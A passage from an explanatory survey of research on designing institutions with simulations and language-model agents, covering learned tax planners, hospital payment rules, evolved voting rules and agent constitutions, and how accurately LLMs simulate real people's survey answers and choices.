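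The test with people was inconclusive. Zheng and colleagues paid US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play in groups of four under each of the four tax systems. They removed trading because no version of its interface was usable enough, and they divided the bracket boundaries by three because people earned less than the trained agents. After they excluded 14 of the 125 games for very low output, the planner's schedule reliably beat the free market on productivity times equality but did about as well as the Saez and US schedules. It beat all three on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players.

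Those results are respectable for taxes learned without any human data. But people also blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the trained agents did not do. The agents had learned in a world with trade, where blocking a potential supplier is a waste of time. The revised version left out the human test. Tacchetti and colleagues, including David Parkes, one of the original researchers, call its results "somewhat equivocal" in a footnote.

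*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole project: the ranking of the tax systems depends on how welfare is measured and on the assumption that people can respond only in the ways the simulation allows. For instance, the agents could shift income between years, but they couldn't hide it or emigrate.

### Workers with biographies

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the two levels but replaced the reward-trained networks with language models. Each of the 100 workers is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a short biography. One is a 32-year-old start-up founder who feels that higher taxes punish success, and another is a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The workers' earning power follows a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data, and each worker chooses how many hours to work.

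Another copy of the model acts as the planner. It can move each of the seven federal tax rates by up to 20 percentage points at the start of a tax year. Each tax year lasts 128 steps so that the workers have time to adjust. The program puts the best schedules so far, and the welfare they produced, into the planner's next prompt, without retraining the model. When Karten and colleagues removed the sentence telling the planner to settle on what had worked, welfare fell from 84.9% of the estimated optimum to 63.0%.

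The planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the 2024 US tax schedule, while a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves on Saez, but in the detailed results the Saez schedules did better in both settings tested. The comparison slightly favors Saez, because the researchers found the Saez schedules by starting from the planner's solution and improving it.

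The 93% figure also needs careful interpretation, because a worker's utility in this test includes a large penalty for being dissatisfied with the tax system. A small language model predicts whether someone with that worker's biography would be satisfied. In one example, an entrepreneur is satisfied because a 32% bracket lets them keep more than 65% of the next dollar they earn. The final tax schedule removed almost all of this penalty for a representative worker, so much of the gain probably came from finding taxes that the model predicts entrepreneurs and teachers would accept.

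The new workers have political opinions and explain their reasons in plain English, and researchers can add a new kind of worker by writing a paragraph. But unlike the older agents, the new workers can't trade or move income between years. The census data supports the simulated spread of wages but not the way hours respond to taxes, which a tax planner most needs to get right.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good tax schedule appeared and drifted when a bad one prevailed.

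Welfare in this economy was higher with more capable models, reaching 90.0% of its maximum with Llama, 97.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2% with GPT-4o. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable agents make good outcomes harder to find, but these workers have few opportunities to exploit the rules or one another.

### Hospital rules written as programs

*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the exploitation of hospital rules. In its simulator, Medi-Sim, an administrator sets the rules and teams of clinicians respond to them. The teams follow fixed formulas and are not language models.

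In each period, patients arrive with a true level of complexity. A coder reports a billing category for each patient, and the teams decide whom to accept, delay or reject and how much effort to spend. The hospital then receives payment based on the reported category, so the coder can increase it by "up-coding", which means reporting a patient as more complex than they are. The teams also compete for bonuses based on a measured performance score. Providers can therefore respond to an incentive through coding, selection, delay, effort and triage.

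Wang and colleagues first varied the rules one at a time. When they raised the probability of an audit from 0 to 50%, up-coding under balanced incentives fell from 0.636 to 0.001, but the teams' preference for easy patients more than doubled. Larger bonuses made the performance score a worse guide to patients' true health. The correlation between the two was already −0.447 with no bonuses and fell to −0.839 with the largest bonus pool. When the hospital assigned its flexible capacity to the teams with the best scores, average waiting rose from 1.88 to 2.23 periods because the capacity didn't go to the longest queues.

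They then searched for better rules over 200 rounds, starting from nine hand-written policies. Each candidate policy is a short program of assignments that an auditor can read line by line. For example, one line of the best program raises the weight on quality of care from 0.35 to 0.55 when waits or rejections pass a threshold. A language model proposes edits to the program, the simulator runs the result, and the search keeps the programs that score well. Work on voting rules uses the same kind of evolutionary search.

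The table shows the main result, measured on random patient streams that the search had not used. The "mixed" objective rewards funds and reputation and penalizes unsafe waiting, up-coding, rejection and insolvency.

| Policy | Mixed score | Waiting | Rejection | Up-coding | Funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, profit-seeking | 13.580 | 1.784 | 0.068 | 0.758 | 7,288 |
| Best hand-written starting policy | 13.607 | 1.674 | 0.058 | 0 | 5,446 |
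| Found by search | 13.876 | 1.727 | 0.033 | 0 | 5,481 |

Compared with the profit-seeking policy, the program found by the search eliminates up-coding, halves rejections and keeps 75% of the funds. Wang and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but the best starting policy, shown in the middle row, is a better baseline because it had already eliminated up-coding. Relative to that policy, the search greatly reduced rejections and slightly increased funds, but made waits slightly longer. When the search started from a single neutral policy, it found nothing better than that policy.

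The results depended as much on the objective as on the search. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only profit, up-coding rose from 0.758 to 0.807. When they rewarded welfare, up-coding stayed at zero and rejection fell from 0.032 to 0.011.

A more serious problem with the mixed result is that the search could edit some of the formulas that govern the providers' behaviour, including the one the coder uses to choose a billing category. The winning program subtracts 100 points from any category that departs too far from the truth, and Wang and colleagues credit this penalty with driving up-coding to zero. A real hospital can forbid up-coding, but it can't edit its staff's motives so that they always obey. Zero up-coding in the simulation therefore doesn't show that the program's incentives would make a self-interested coder honest.

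Wang and colleagues tested Medi-Sim against nine findings from health economics, such as that payment by diagnosis encourages up-coding and that extra capacity shortens waits. It reproduced the direction of all nine effects, which makes it a reasonable tool for spotting side effects. They did not calibrate it to any real hospital, so the test doesn't support using it to estimate the size of effects or to choose between two policies with similar scores.

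### Why more searching can make errors worse

A planner optimises against the agents it is given, so any flaws in those agents affect what it learns. For example, DeepMind's planner learned to neglect the richest player because it trained on players that maximised their returns.

Searching over more rules selects for these errors instead of averaging them out. Suppose 100 rules are equally good in reality, but a simulator scores some too high and others too low. The search will pick the rule whose score is most inflated. With billions of simulated steps, a planner can find very unusual rules that score well only because of a mistake in the simulated agents, and rerunning the same simulation will only reproduce the high score.

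Medi-Sim's audit experiment shows how this could happen with a real reform. Audits moved the pressure from billing to the selection of patients, and Wang and colleagues could see this because their simulator includes selection. If it had modelled only billing, the audits would have looked like a complete success. Real providers surely have more than five ways to respond, and a search will tend to favour rules that push the pressure into one the simulator leaves out. Medi-Sim, for example, leaves out patients who go elsewhere because of a hospital's policies or reputation.

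Researchers can reduce the risk by training a planner against several kinds of agent and preferring rules that do well with all of them. This helps only if the agents differ in how they respond to the rules. If one language model plays a hundred people with different biographies, all hundred may respond to a tax in the same unrealistic way.

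## Voting rules and constitutions written by language models

Medi-Sim uses evolutionary search with a language model to find hospital rules. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for this kind of search. A language model writes candidate programs, and a fixed piece of code called the evaluator runs and scores each one. The search keeps some of the better programs and shows them to the model, which writes variations on them. The evaluator then scores these, and the cycle repeats. The search doesn't retrain the model, so all improvement comes from the growing stock of good programs.

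The method suits any problem where a computer can score an answer quickly, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes uses from physics to electricity grids. It also suits rules for groups, because the candidates are text. Koster and colleagues had to study their neural planner before they could replace it with a readable formula, whereas this method produces a formula or a list of instructions from the start.

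### Dividing a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside some money, residents vote on possible projects, and a rule turns the votes into a list of projects to fund. The most common rule funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out, which can leave a large minority with nothing. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) presents LLMRule, a system that searches for rules that produce high welfare and are fair to minorities.

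Suppose that ten residents have a budget of 100 and vote on three projects:

| Project | Cost | Approved by |
|---|---|---|
| Sports hall | 90 | Residents 1–6 |
| Library | 50 | Residents 1–5 |
| Playground | 40 | Residents 7–10 |

The city can afford either the hall alone or the library and the playground together. One of LLMRule's welfare measures defines each resident's satisfaction as the total cost of the funded projects they approved, then adds up the satisfaction of all residents. The hall scores 6 × 90 = 540, and the library and playground together score 5 × 50 + 4 × 40 = 410. LLMRule divides each score by the highest possible total, so the hall gets 1 and the library and playground get 0.76.

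Under the fairness measure, each resident controls an equal share of the budget, here 10. If a group agrees on some projects and its members' shares would pay for them, each member deserves at least the satisfaction those projects would bring. The library's five supporters qualify with 50 between them, and the playground's four qualify with 40, but the hall's six supporters have only 60, which wouldn't pay for it. For each qualifying group, the measure divides the least satisfied member's satisfaction by what each member deserves, caps the result at 1, and then averages across groups. Building the hall scores 0.5, because the library's supporters also like the hall but the playground's supporters get nothing. Building the library and the playground scores 1.

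A rule's score in each election is its welfare, minus 1 if its fairness falls below a threshold. Thach and colleagues generally set the threshold at the level the fairest existing rule achieved on the training elections. If the threshold is 0.95, the hall scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the other two projects score 0.76. A rule gets no credit for exceeding the threshold, so the search raises welfare as far as it can while keeping fairness just above it.

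The model, GPT-4o mini, writes a function that gives each project a priority. The city then funds projects in that order, skipping any it can't afford. The search keeps 20 rules at a time for up to 20 rounds, which typically takes half an hour. One of the resulting rules sets a project's priority to

√(share of voters who approve it) / (1 + cost / budget)

In the example, the library scores 0.47, the playground 0.45 and the hall 0.41, so the city builds the library and the playground. The square root reduces the advantage of very popular projects, and dividing by a term that rises with cost favours cheaper projects. Both effects tend to leave money for minorities.

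### Results on real ballots

Thach and colleagues used 617 real elections from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, 137 for the search and 480 for testing. They mainly compared LLMRule with the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it with their combined shares. This often leaves much of the budget unspent, so the method needs a second step to spend the rest. Comparing LLMRule with the version that lacks this step would unfairly favor LLMRule.

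These are the averages for the 225 largest elections in which voters approved or rejected each project:

| Rule | Welfare | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible welfare | 1 | 0.536 |
| Most approvals first | 0.971 | 0.686 |
| Equal Shares, budget partly unspent | 0.470 | 0.806 |
| Equal Shares, remainder spent on popular projects | 0.797 | 0.927 |
| LLMRule | 0.814 | 0.901 |
| Equal Shares, remainder spent by LLMRule | 0.774 | 0.943 |

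LLMRule produced slightly more welfare than the completed version of Equal Shares but slightly less fairness, which is a different trade-off rather than a clear improvement. In 133 smaller elections, it scored marginally higher on both welfare (0.802 against 0.780) and fairness (0.940 against 0.938). Those elections all took place outside the United States, while the approval-ballot elections used in the search were all American, so the rules seem to carry over well to other countries.

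LLMRule's advantage mostly disappears when satisfaction depends on the number of funded projects instead of their cost. By this measure, LLMRule scored 0.986 for welfare and 0.941 for fairness in the large elections, while funding the most approved projects first scored 0.984 and 0.967. In the 122 large elections where voters distributed points among projects, LLMRule gained about one point of welfare over the ordinary greedy rule (0.972 against 0.961) and lost a little fairness (0.993 against 1). These gains are small, but it is still impressive that a cheap model roughly matched rules that specialists had developed by hand.

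Mathematicians have proved that Equal Shares, one of the specialists' rules, satisfies certain fairness conditions in every election, whereas LLMRule only has a good record. Averages don't show this advantage. If the sports hall in the example cost 50 instead of 90, its priority under the evolved rule would rise to 0.52, and the city would spend its whole budget on the hall and the library. The playground's four supporters would get nothing, although their shares would have paid for it. Equal Shares would still build the playground, because nobody else can spend those shares. The last rule in the table is a sensible compromise. It runs Equal Shares first and lets LLMRule spend the remainder, which keeps the proven guarantees because funding more projects can't make any voter less satisfied.

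Thach and colleagues also ran the search on 100 artificial elections, and the resulting rules were noticeably less fair in real ones. In the smaller real elections, their fairness was 0.863, compared with 0.940 for rules trained on real ballots, though their welfare was higher (0.884 against 0.802). They were probably less fair because even the fairest existing rules score only about 0.78 for fairness in the artificial elections, so the same formula set a looser fairness threshold.

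Even when a rule is written as readable code, someone has to read it, because the model's description of the rule can be wrong. The model described one evolved rule for elections with points as ensuring that the N projects with the highest valuations are included. In the code, N is the number of voters. Elections have more voters than projects, so the "top N" includes every project, and the step only changes negative priorities to zero. Anyone who relied on the description would misunderstand the rule, but a programmer can find the mistake in a few minutes by reading the code, which would be impossible with a neural network.

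### What recorded ballots leave out

LLMRule's evaluator replays old ballots, so voters and the people who propose projects can't react to the new rule. In the original example, the sports club could split its hall into two stages that cost 45 each. If the same six residents approved both, each stage would have a priority of 0.53 and the city would fund both before anything else. The hall would then be built instead of the library and the playground. Voters might also change their ballots, and *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether LLM voters do so. Koster and colleagues tested their learned rules on new groups of people, who were free to respond, but nobody has yet voted under LLMRule.

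In some settings, designers can build protection against strategic behaviour into the search. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, had a model write rules for deciding who wins an auction. In the type of auction they studied, bidders have no reason to lie if a winner who raises her bid still wins and payments follow a known formula. The model's rules often broke the first condition, so hand-written code corrected each rule by raising the price that the winner had to beat before the evaluator scored the rule. The correction can reduce revenue, and the search takes this loss into account. LLMRule has no such step, and one would be harder to write for elections because they have no payments to adjust.

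### A constitution for six agents

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) applies evolutionary search to a whole society, made up of six LLM agents that live on a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three agents collect wood for a shelter, and three collect stone and gems for a market. Agents see only the squares next to them. Each turn, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing resources, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so agents have a reason to sabotage even their teammates.

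A constitution in this project is a list of instructions that the researchers add to every agent's prompt. Its stability score is

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

with negative totals counted as zero. Productivity is the completed share of the two building projects, survival is the share of agents alive at the end, and conflict rises with the number of attacks and thefts. The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival can't exceed one third and the score can't exceed 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

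| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 0 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written directly by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The search began with the hostile constitution and dropped the violence almost immediately. The last big improvement came at the 23rd of 30 iterations, with a rule that agents deposit needed resources as soon as they are carrying them. Under the "helpful, harmless, honest" constitution, agents carrying wood often stopped to announce where they had found it. The evolved constitution allows an announcement only when an agent finds a rich supply. Its agents still coordinated because they all followed the same specific instructions and had little to discuss.

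Survival was the same under all three peaceful constitutions, so the evolved one won mainly through productivity. It is more like a good work routine than a constitution in the usual sense, since it doesn't settle disputes or limit anyone's power. The score also can't show whether a constitution protects weaker members, because the Overseer removes four agents whatever the rules are.

### How fair was the comparison?

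Claude did not have the stability score or its weights when it designed its constitution, although Kumar, Saito and colleagues write that it had explicit knowledge of the objective. Their prompt only described the game, including that it had no explicit winner, and asked for four to six rules. Claude also had a single attempt, while the search could test and revise its rules over 30 iterations. The gap between 0.332 and 0.556 is therefore good evidence that trial and error helps, but weak evidence that a model with the same information couldn't write an equally good constitution.

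The 0.556 average is slightly too high because two of its ten runs came from the search itself, which picked this constitution partly for doing well in those runs. If both runs scored 0.577, the search's best result, the other eight averaged about 0.551.

The search was a bigger source of luck. Kumar, Saito and colleagues ran it five times. Three searches used a single population of constitutions, and their best scores were 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. The other two kept three separate populations, moved the best constitutions between them every five iterations, and reached 0.530 and 0.577. Separate populations probably help because a bad idea, such as constant messaging, can take over one without taking over the others, but two searches are limited evidence.

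The published settings also seem inconsistent with the results. After the eliminations, the agents have only 180 turns between them, and gathering yields one unit per turn, so it is hard to see how they could complete 91% of two projects that together need 300 units. The ranking may well be right if all the constitutions ran in the same world, but nobody could reproduce the scores from the paper alone.

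### The same method in other worlds

All of these agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and Kumar, Saito and colleagues left transfer to later work. Members of the same team then tried the method elsewhere. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares evolved constitutions with no constitution and with rules that the agents proposed and voted on every ten turns. The team evolved a separate constitution for each of three worlds, so the study tested the method more than the transfer of any one constitution. It also used GPT-OSS-120B throughout.

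In a longer version of the grid world, the evolved constitution scored 0.458 and the agents' own rules scored 0.319. In a contribution game, the scores were 0.472 and 0.376. In a market where agents bargained in pairs, neither kind of rule did reliably better than no rules. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on what the other side privately wants, so a general instruction adds little to the agents' own judgement.

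The contribution game also provided a test of what happens when circumstances change and the rules do not. Each player gets 10 tokens per round, and the pot's multiplier starts at 1.5. The evolved constitution tells every agent to contribute all 10 and to spend a token on punishing anyone who contributed less. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier but left the constitution alone:

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved constitution |
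|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, players who all contribute their 10 tokens get back only 7.5 each, so the whole group ends up poorer. The agents kept contributing everything because they were following their constitution. Agents who wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adapt. Niranjani and colleagues recommend evolving a first draft and then letting the agents amend it, which seems right, although they have not tested the combination.

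They also argue that punishment explains much of the evolved constitution's success, and note that self-governing agents never proposed that one agent pay to punish another in any of 30 runs. These agents preferred penalties applied by a central authority. No such authority existed, unlike in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, where agents write their fishing laws as programs that take effect. But the reported level of conflict, which in this game measures spending on punishment, was zero in every run. A threat can work without being carried out, but perhaps the agents contributed 10 tokens because their instructions said so. If so, the result depends on agents that are inclined to obey, which is also the weakness of Medi-Sim's zero up-coding.

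### When free riders can search too

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two factions separate constitutions and let each evolve against the other. In the main experiment, three Blue cooperators and three Red free riders played a contribution game for 20 rounds. Each agent started with 100 units and could contribute, punish, send a message or do nothing. Under Blue's first constitution, agents were to contribute at least 60% of what they had and punish persistent free riders. Under Red's, they were to announce high contributions but give at most 15%. An evolutionary search revised the two constitutions alternately for 30 generations.

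Blue's stability score rose from 0.370 to 0.777, and Red's rose more, from 0.177 to 0.782. Blue had nearly reached its final score by the tenth generation, when Red was still at about 0.44. Red's later gains therefore came with almost no loss to Blue, which suggests that Red had begun to contribute instead of finding better ways to exploit Blue. Kumar, Singh and colleagues explain that Red had to contribute something to avoid punishment, and Blue had to punish to keep contributions high. The factions also finished with similar scores when the pot's multiplier was 1.2, 2 or 3.

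Cooperation seems to have survived, but the study does not report how much the agents contributed, and a high score doesn't prove that a faction was contributing. In another run, the search rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score. Red began with an instruction never to contribute and scored 0.823 in the first generation, and Blue's score stayed close to 0.20 in every generation with usable results. The cooperative outcome therefore depended on Red wanting a share of the pot. Punishment can persuade a greedy opponent to contribute, but it has much less effect on one that will accept losses to do harm.

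Kumar, Singh and colleagues also tested the constitution evolved in the original grid world against attack. They made the grid larger, removed the Overseer and gave each faction, Red and Blue, its own building projects. At first, each faction's score depended only on its own results, and Red just learned to build. The researchers then rewarded Red for the difference between its score and Blue's. With Blue's constitution fixed, Red never matched Blue's score in 30 generations of search. It trailed by 0.27 on average and by 0.08 at its closest.

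A much simpler opponent defeated the fixed rules. The researchers wrote a 20-line program that walks to the nearest agent outside its own faction and attacks it. The program eliminated every Blue agent by the eighth turn, reducing Blue's score to zero. The evolved constitution had survived the search because the search was weak.

The weakness came partly from noise. When the search rewarded Red only for harming Blue and tested each candidate in two simulations, Red improved for five generations and then got worse. Its constitution gradually filled with rules about gathering and building, which earned it no reward. With five simulations per candidate, Red held Blue's score between 0.13 and 0.40 for all 30 generations. A designer who tests a rule with a small, noisy search for exploits could therefore conclude that the rule is safe when slightly more simulations would have revealed an exploit.

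Letting Blue adapt did not help it either. When both factions searched for the largest lead over the other, they finished roughly level on average, whereas Blue had stayed ahead with its fixed constitution. Blue's own score was also lower, at 0.191 in the last generation compared with 0.566 at the end of the run with the fixed constitution. This is partly because both factions were now optimising their lead rather than their welfare. These are also single runs, and another pair might differ. Red did best, finishing 0.415 ahead, when it could see the actions of all six agents and Blue could see only those of its own three.

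The most effective protection for Blue was a change to the simulated world's attack rules. Kumar, Singh and colleagues cut a lone attacker's chance of success from 25% to 5% and gave attackers with an ally next to the target a 60% chance. Red rarely managed to coordinate, and its average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66, although Blue's instructions had not changed. Real institutions use a similar rule when they require two signatures on a payment.

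### Testing rules against a growing set of opponents

Work on competitive games suggests a better way to search for robust rules. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. Programs evolved against one fixed opponent each beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs. When the researchers evolved each new program against all the previous winners, the programs gradually became better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from adding each new champion to the set of opponents in a capture-the-flag game.

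In the constitutional arms race, by contrast, each faction trained only against its opponent's latest constitution, so it could lose its defences against older attacks. Keeping the old attackers would be an easy improvement, and a designer could add hand-written ones such as the 20-line program. It is less clear whether the resulting constitutions would be good to live under, since Core War rewards only victory. Kumar, Singh and colleagues have not tested whether a cooperative constitution that evolved under attack withstands a new attacker better than one that evolved without attacks.

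## How well simulated people stand in for real ones

The evolved constitutions govern AI agents, but finding rules for people through simulation requires simulated people who react as real ones would. Several teams have measured how closely they match by asking people and their simulated counterparts the same questions.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised and retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, is the best-known test. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, about topics from their childhoods to their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and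 took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate each person, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

The original version became known for an accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, but the simulations did not get 85% of the answers right. People often change their answers when they retake a survey, so Park and colleagues divided the simulations' accuracy by the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and also tests simulations that receive the person's answers to other survey questions:

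| Source of the prediction | Answers that match the person's | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

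The last column overstates how good the simulations are, because a program that gives everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. Giving the model the interview closes half of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, and giving it both the interview and the surveys closes two-thirds.

A simulation could also match people's answers more often than people repeat them. Suppose everyone has a settled answer to a yes/no question and gives it 88% of the time. Two answers from the same person will agree about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but a simulation that always gave the settled answer would be right 88% of the time. A score of 100% on the adjusted scale would therefore still leave room for improvement.

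Even so, the gain over demographic facts is large, and it doesn't come from people just telling the interviewer their survey answers. The researchers removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, and the interviews directly answered only about one in ten of the rest. The model inferred many others, for example that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Most of the gain remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, which lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%.

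### Good averages, poor individuals

A designer may only need to predict the average response to a rule, rather than how each individual will respond. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants in total. The experiments measured 476 treatment effects, which are the differences that treatments make to the average response, such as how much a message changes support for a policy. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate people's responses with and without each treatment, then compared the predicted differences with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters.

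Results for individuals are much worse. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins and their human counterparts then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

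| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over no information at all, and the correlation of about 0.2 is weak.

An invented example shows how both sets of results can be true. Four people contribute to a common pot under an old rule and then under a new one, and a model simulates all four:

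| Person | Real, old rule | Real, new rule | Simulated, old rule | Simulated, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Ben | 12 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Cara | 4 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Dev | 16 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Average | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

The simulation gets the average effect exactly right, at +3, although its prediction of each person's change is wrong by 5 or 7. Individual differences cancel out in the average, so the model only has to predict how people respond in general. If its predictions were 2 units too high under both rules, it would still get the effect right, because the error cancels when the result under one rule is subtracted from the result under the other.

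How well an institution works often depends on individual differences that an average hides. The simulation would not show a designer that Ben and Dev give less under the new rule. If the old rule had suspended anyone who gave less than 5, it would have suspended two of the real people and none of the simulated ones. Similarly, under the proportional rule in the common-pool experiment, a player who returned nothing even once dropped out of the game.

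The twins' average was also inaccurate, differing from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations across the 164 outcomes. A random survey of n people typically misses the true average by about 1/√n standard deviations, so the twins were about as accurate as a survey of eight people (Peng and colleagues estimated ten). Adding more twins would not help much, because they share the same errors.

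Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three reforms would raise contributions by 1, 2 and 4 units and a model predicts 5, 10 and 20, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is five times too large. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the simulations with interviews and surveys had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects but overestimated them by a median factor of 4.9. A designer who relied on such predictions could rank reforms correctly and still adopt one that costs more than it is worth.

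Predictions also get worse when one factor changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions matter a lot because most real institutions combine rules that affect one another, such as a tax, an audit and a fine.

### Better simulations in 2026

One problem with digital twins was that they resembled one another more than the people they were meant to simulate. Newer models with richer data have partly fixed this. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched those of a generic simulation, not based on any particular person, 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. When they gave it the person's interview and surveys, the figures were 64% and 73%.

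The simulated population also became more realistic, although the errors did not disappear:

| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The second and third rows show that simulated people are too consistent: someone who is conservative on one issue is too likely to be conservative on the others. A simulated assembly of such people would split into two camps more often than a real one, and a designer might conclude that cross-party deals are hopeless. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, similarly found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups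 and that nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions.

Park and colleagues' results look much better than Peng's, and the newer model is probably only part of the reason. The simulations with surveys used some of a person's attitudes to predict other attitudes in the same survey, whereas the twins faced new studies on unrelated subjects. Park and colleagues themselves warn that an interview about fashion would be little use for predicting exercise. Someone who wants to know how people would behave under a new institution is usually in the twins' position. (Three of Park's team later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but the paper reports the failures in detail.)

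Two smaller studies suggest that knowing what someone is like isn't enough to predict what they will do. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 46 adults completed a one-hour interview with a language model and then answered 25 dilemmas. Follow-up questions that adapted to each person's answers helped the model infer their personality but not predict their decisions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models predict personality scores with low average error by staying close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

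### Behaviour under an unfamiliar rule

The economic games in Park and colleagues' study bear most directly on institutions, because participants had to choose between their own earnings and other people's. They included a public goods game (a contribution game like the one in the first section) and a prisoner's dilemma. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulations had about the same error, 0.27 when built from demographic facts and 0.29 when built from interviews and surveys. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games, so more accurate predictions were possible.

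The simulated players chose the highest-earning option more often than real people did. Fine-tuning (further training) an open model on other participants' choices in the same games reduced the error to 0.24, but the model then gave nearly all the simulated players the same answer and made them contribute too much. These errors would lead a designer to overestimate the need for a fine when the players are too selfish, and to see no need for one when they are too generous.

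Small errors can also grow when people interact repeatedly. In the common-pool game, suppose the planner offers the whole pool of 200 units every round. If players return 72% of what they receive, the pool stays full for 40 rounds. If they return 65%, it shrinks by 9% a round and ends with fewer than 5 units. A simulation that is off by seven percentage points, which would be excellent in a survey, can therefore be wrong about whether the resource survives. The DeepMind team could reduce this risk by training clones on recordings of that one game.

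In Chupilkin's market of LLM traders, outcomes depended heavily on the details of the trading rules. When sellers posted prices, buyers received 83.7% of the gains from trade, but when the same buyers posted prices, they received only 14.3%. The order of moves and the way traders met also mattered. When traders bargained in random pairs, prices were closer to the competitive level than under any other rule, but they completed only 1.91 of the three worthwhile trades per period. A researcher who looked only at prices would have thought that bargaining worked well. Chupilkin argues that rules about who can talk to whom should matter too, but he did not test them.

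He also ran no human traders, so the study shows that LLM agents respond strongly to rules but doesn't show that they respond as people do. Based on previous experiments, he expected near-competitive results from the continuous double auction, but the agents realised only 71.5% of the possible surplus. The central clearing rule was the best of the five for three of the four models, probably because each trader has to make only one offer. A simulated result seems more likely to hold for people if it depends mostly on the rule's arithmetic rather than on the agents' judgement.

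### One sentence in the prompt

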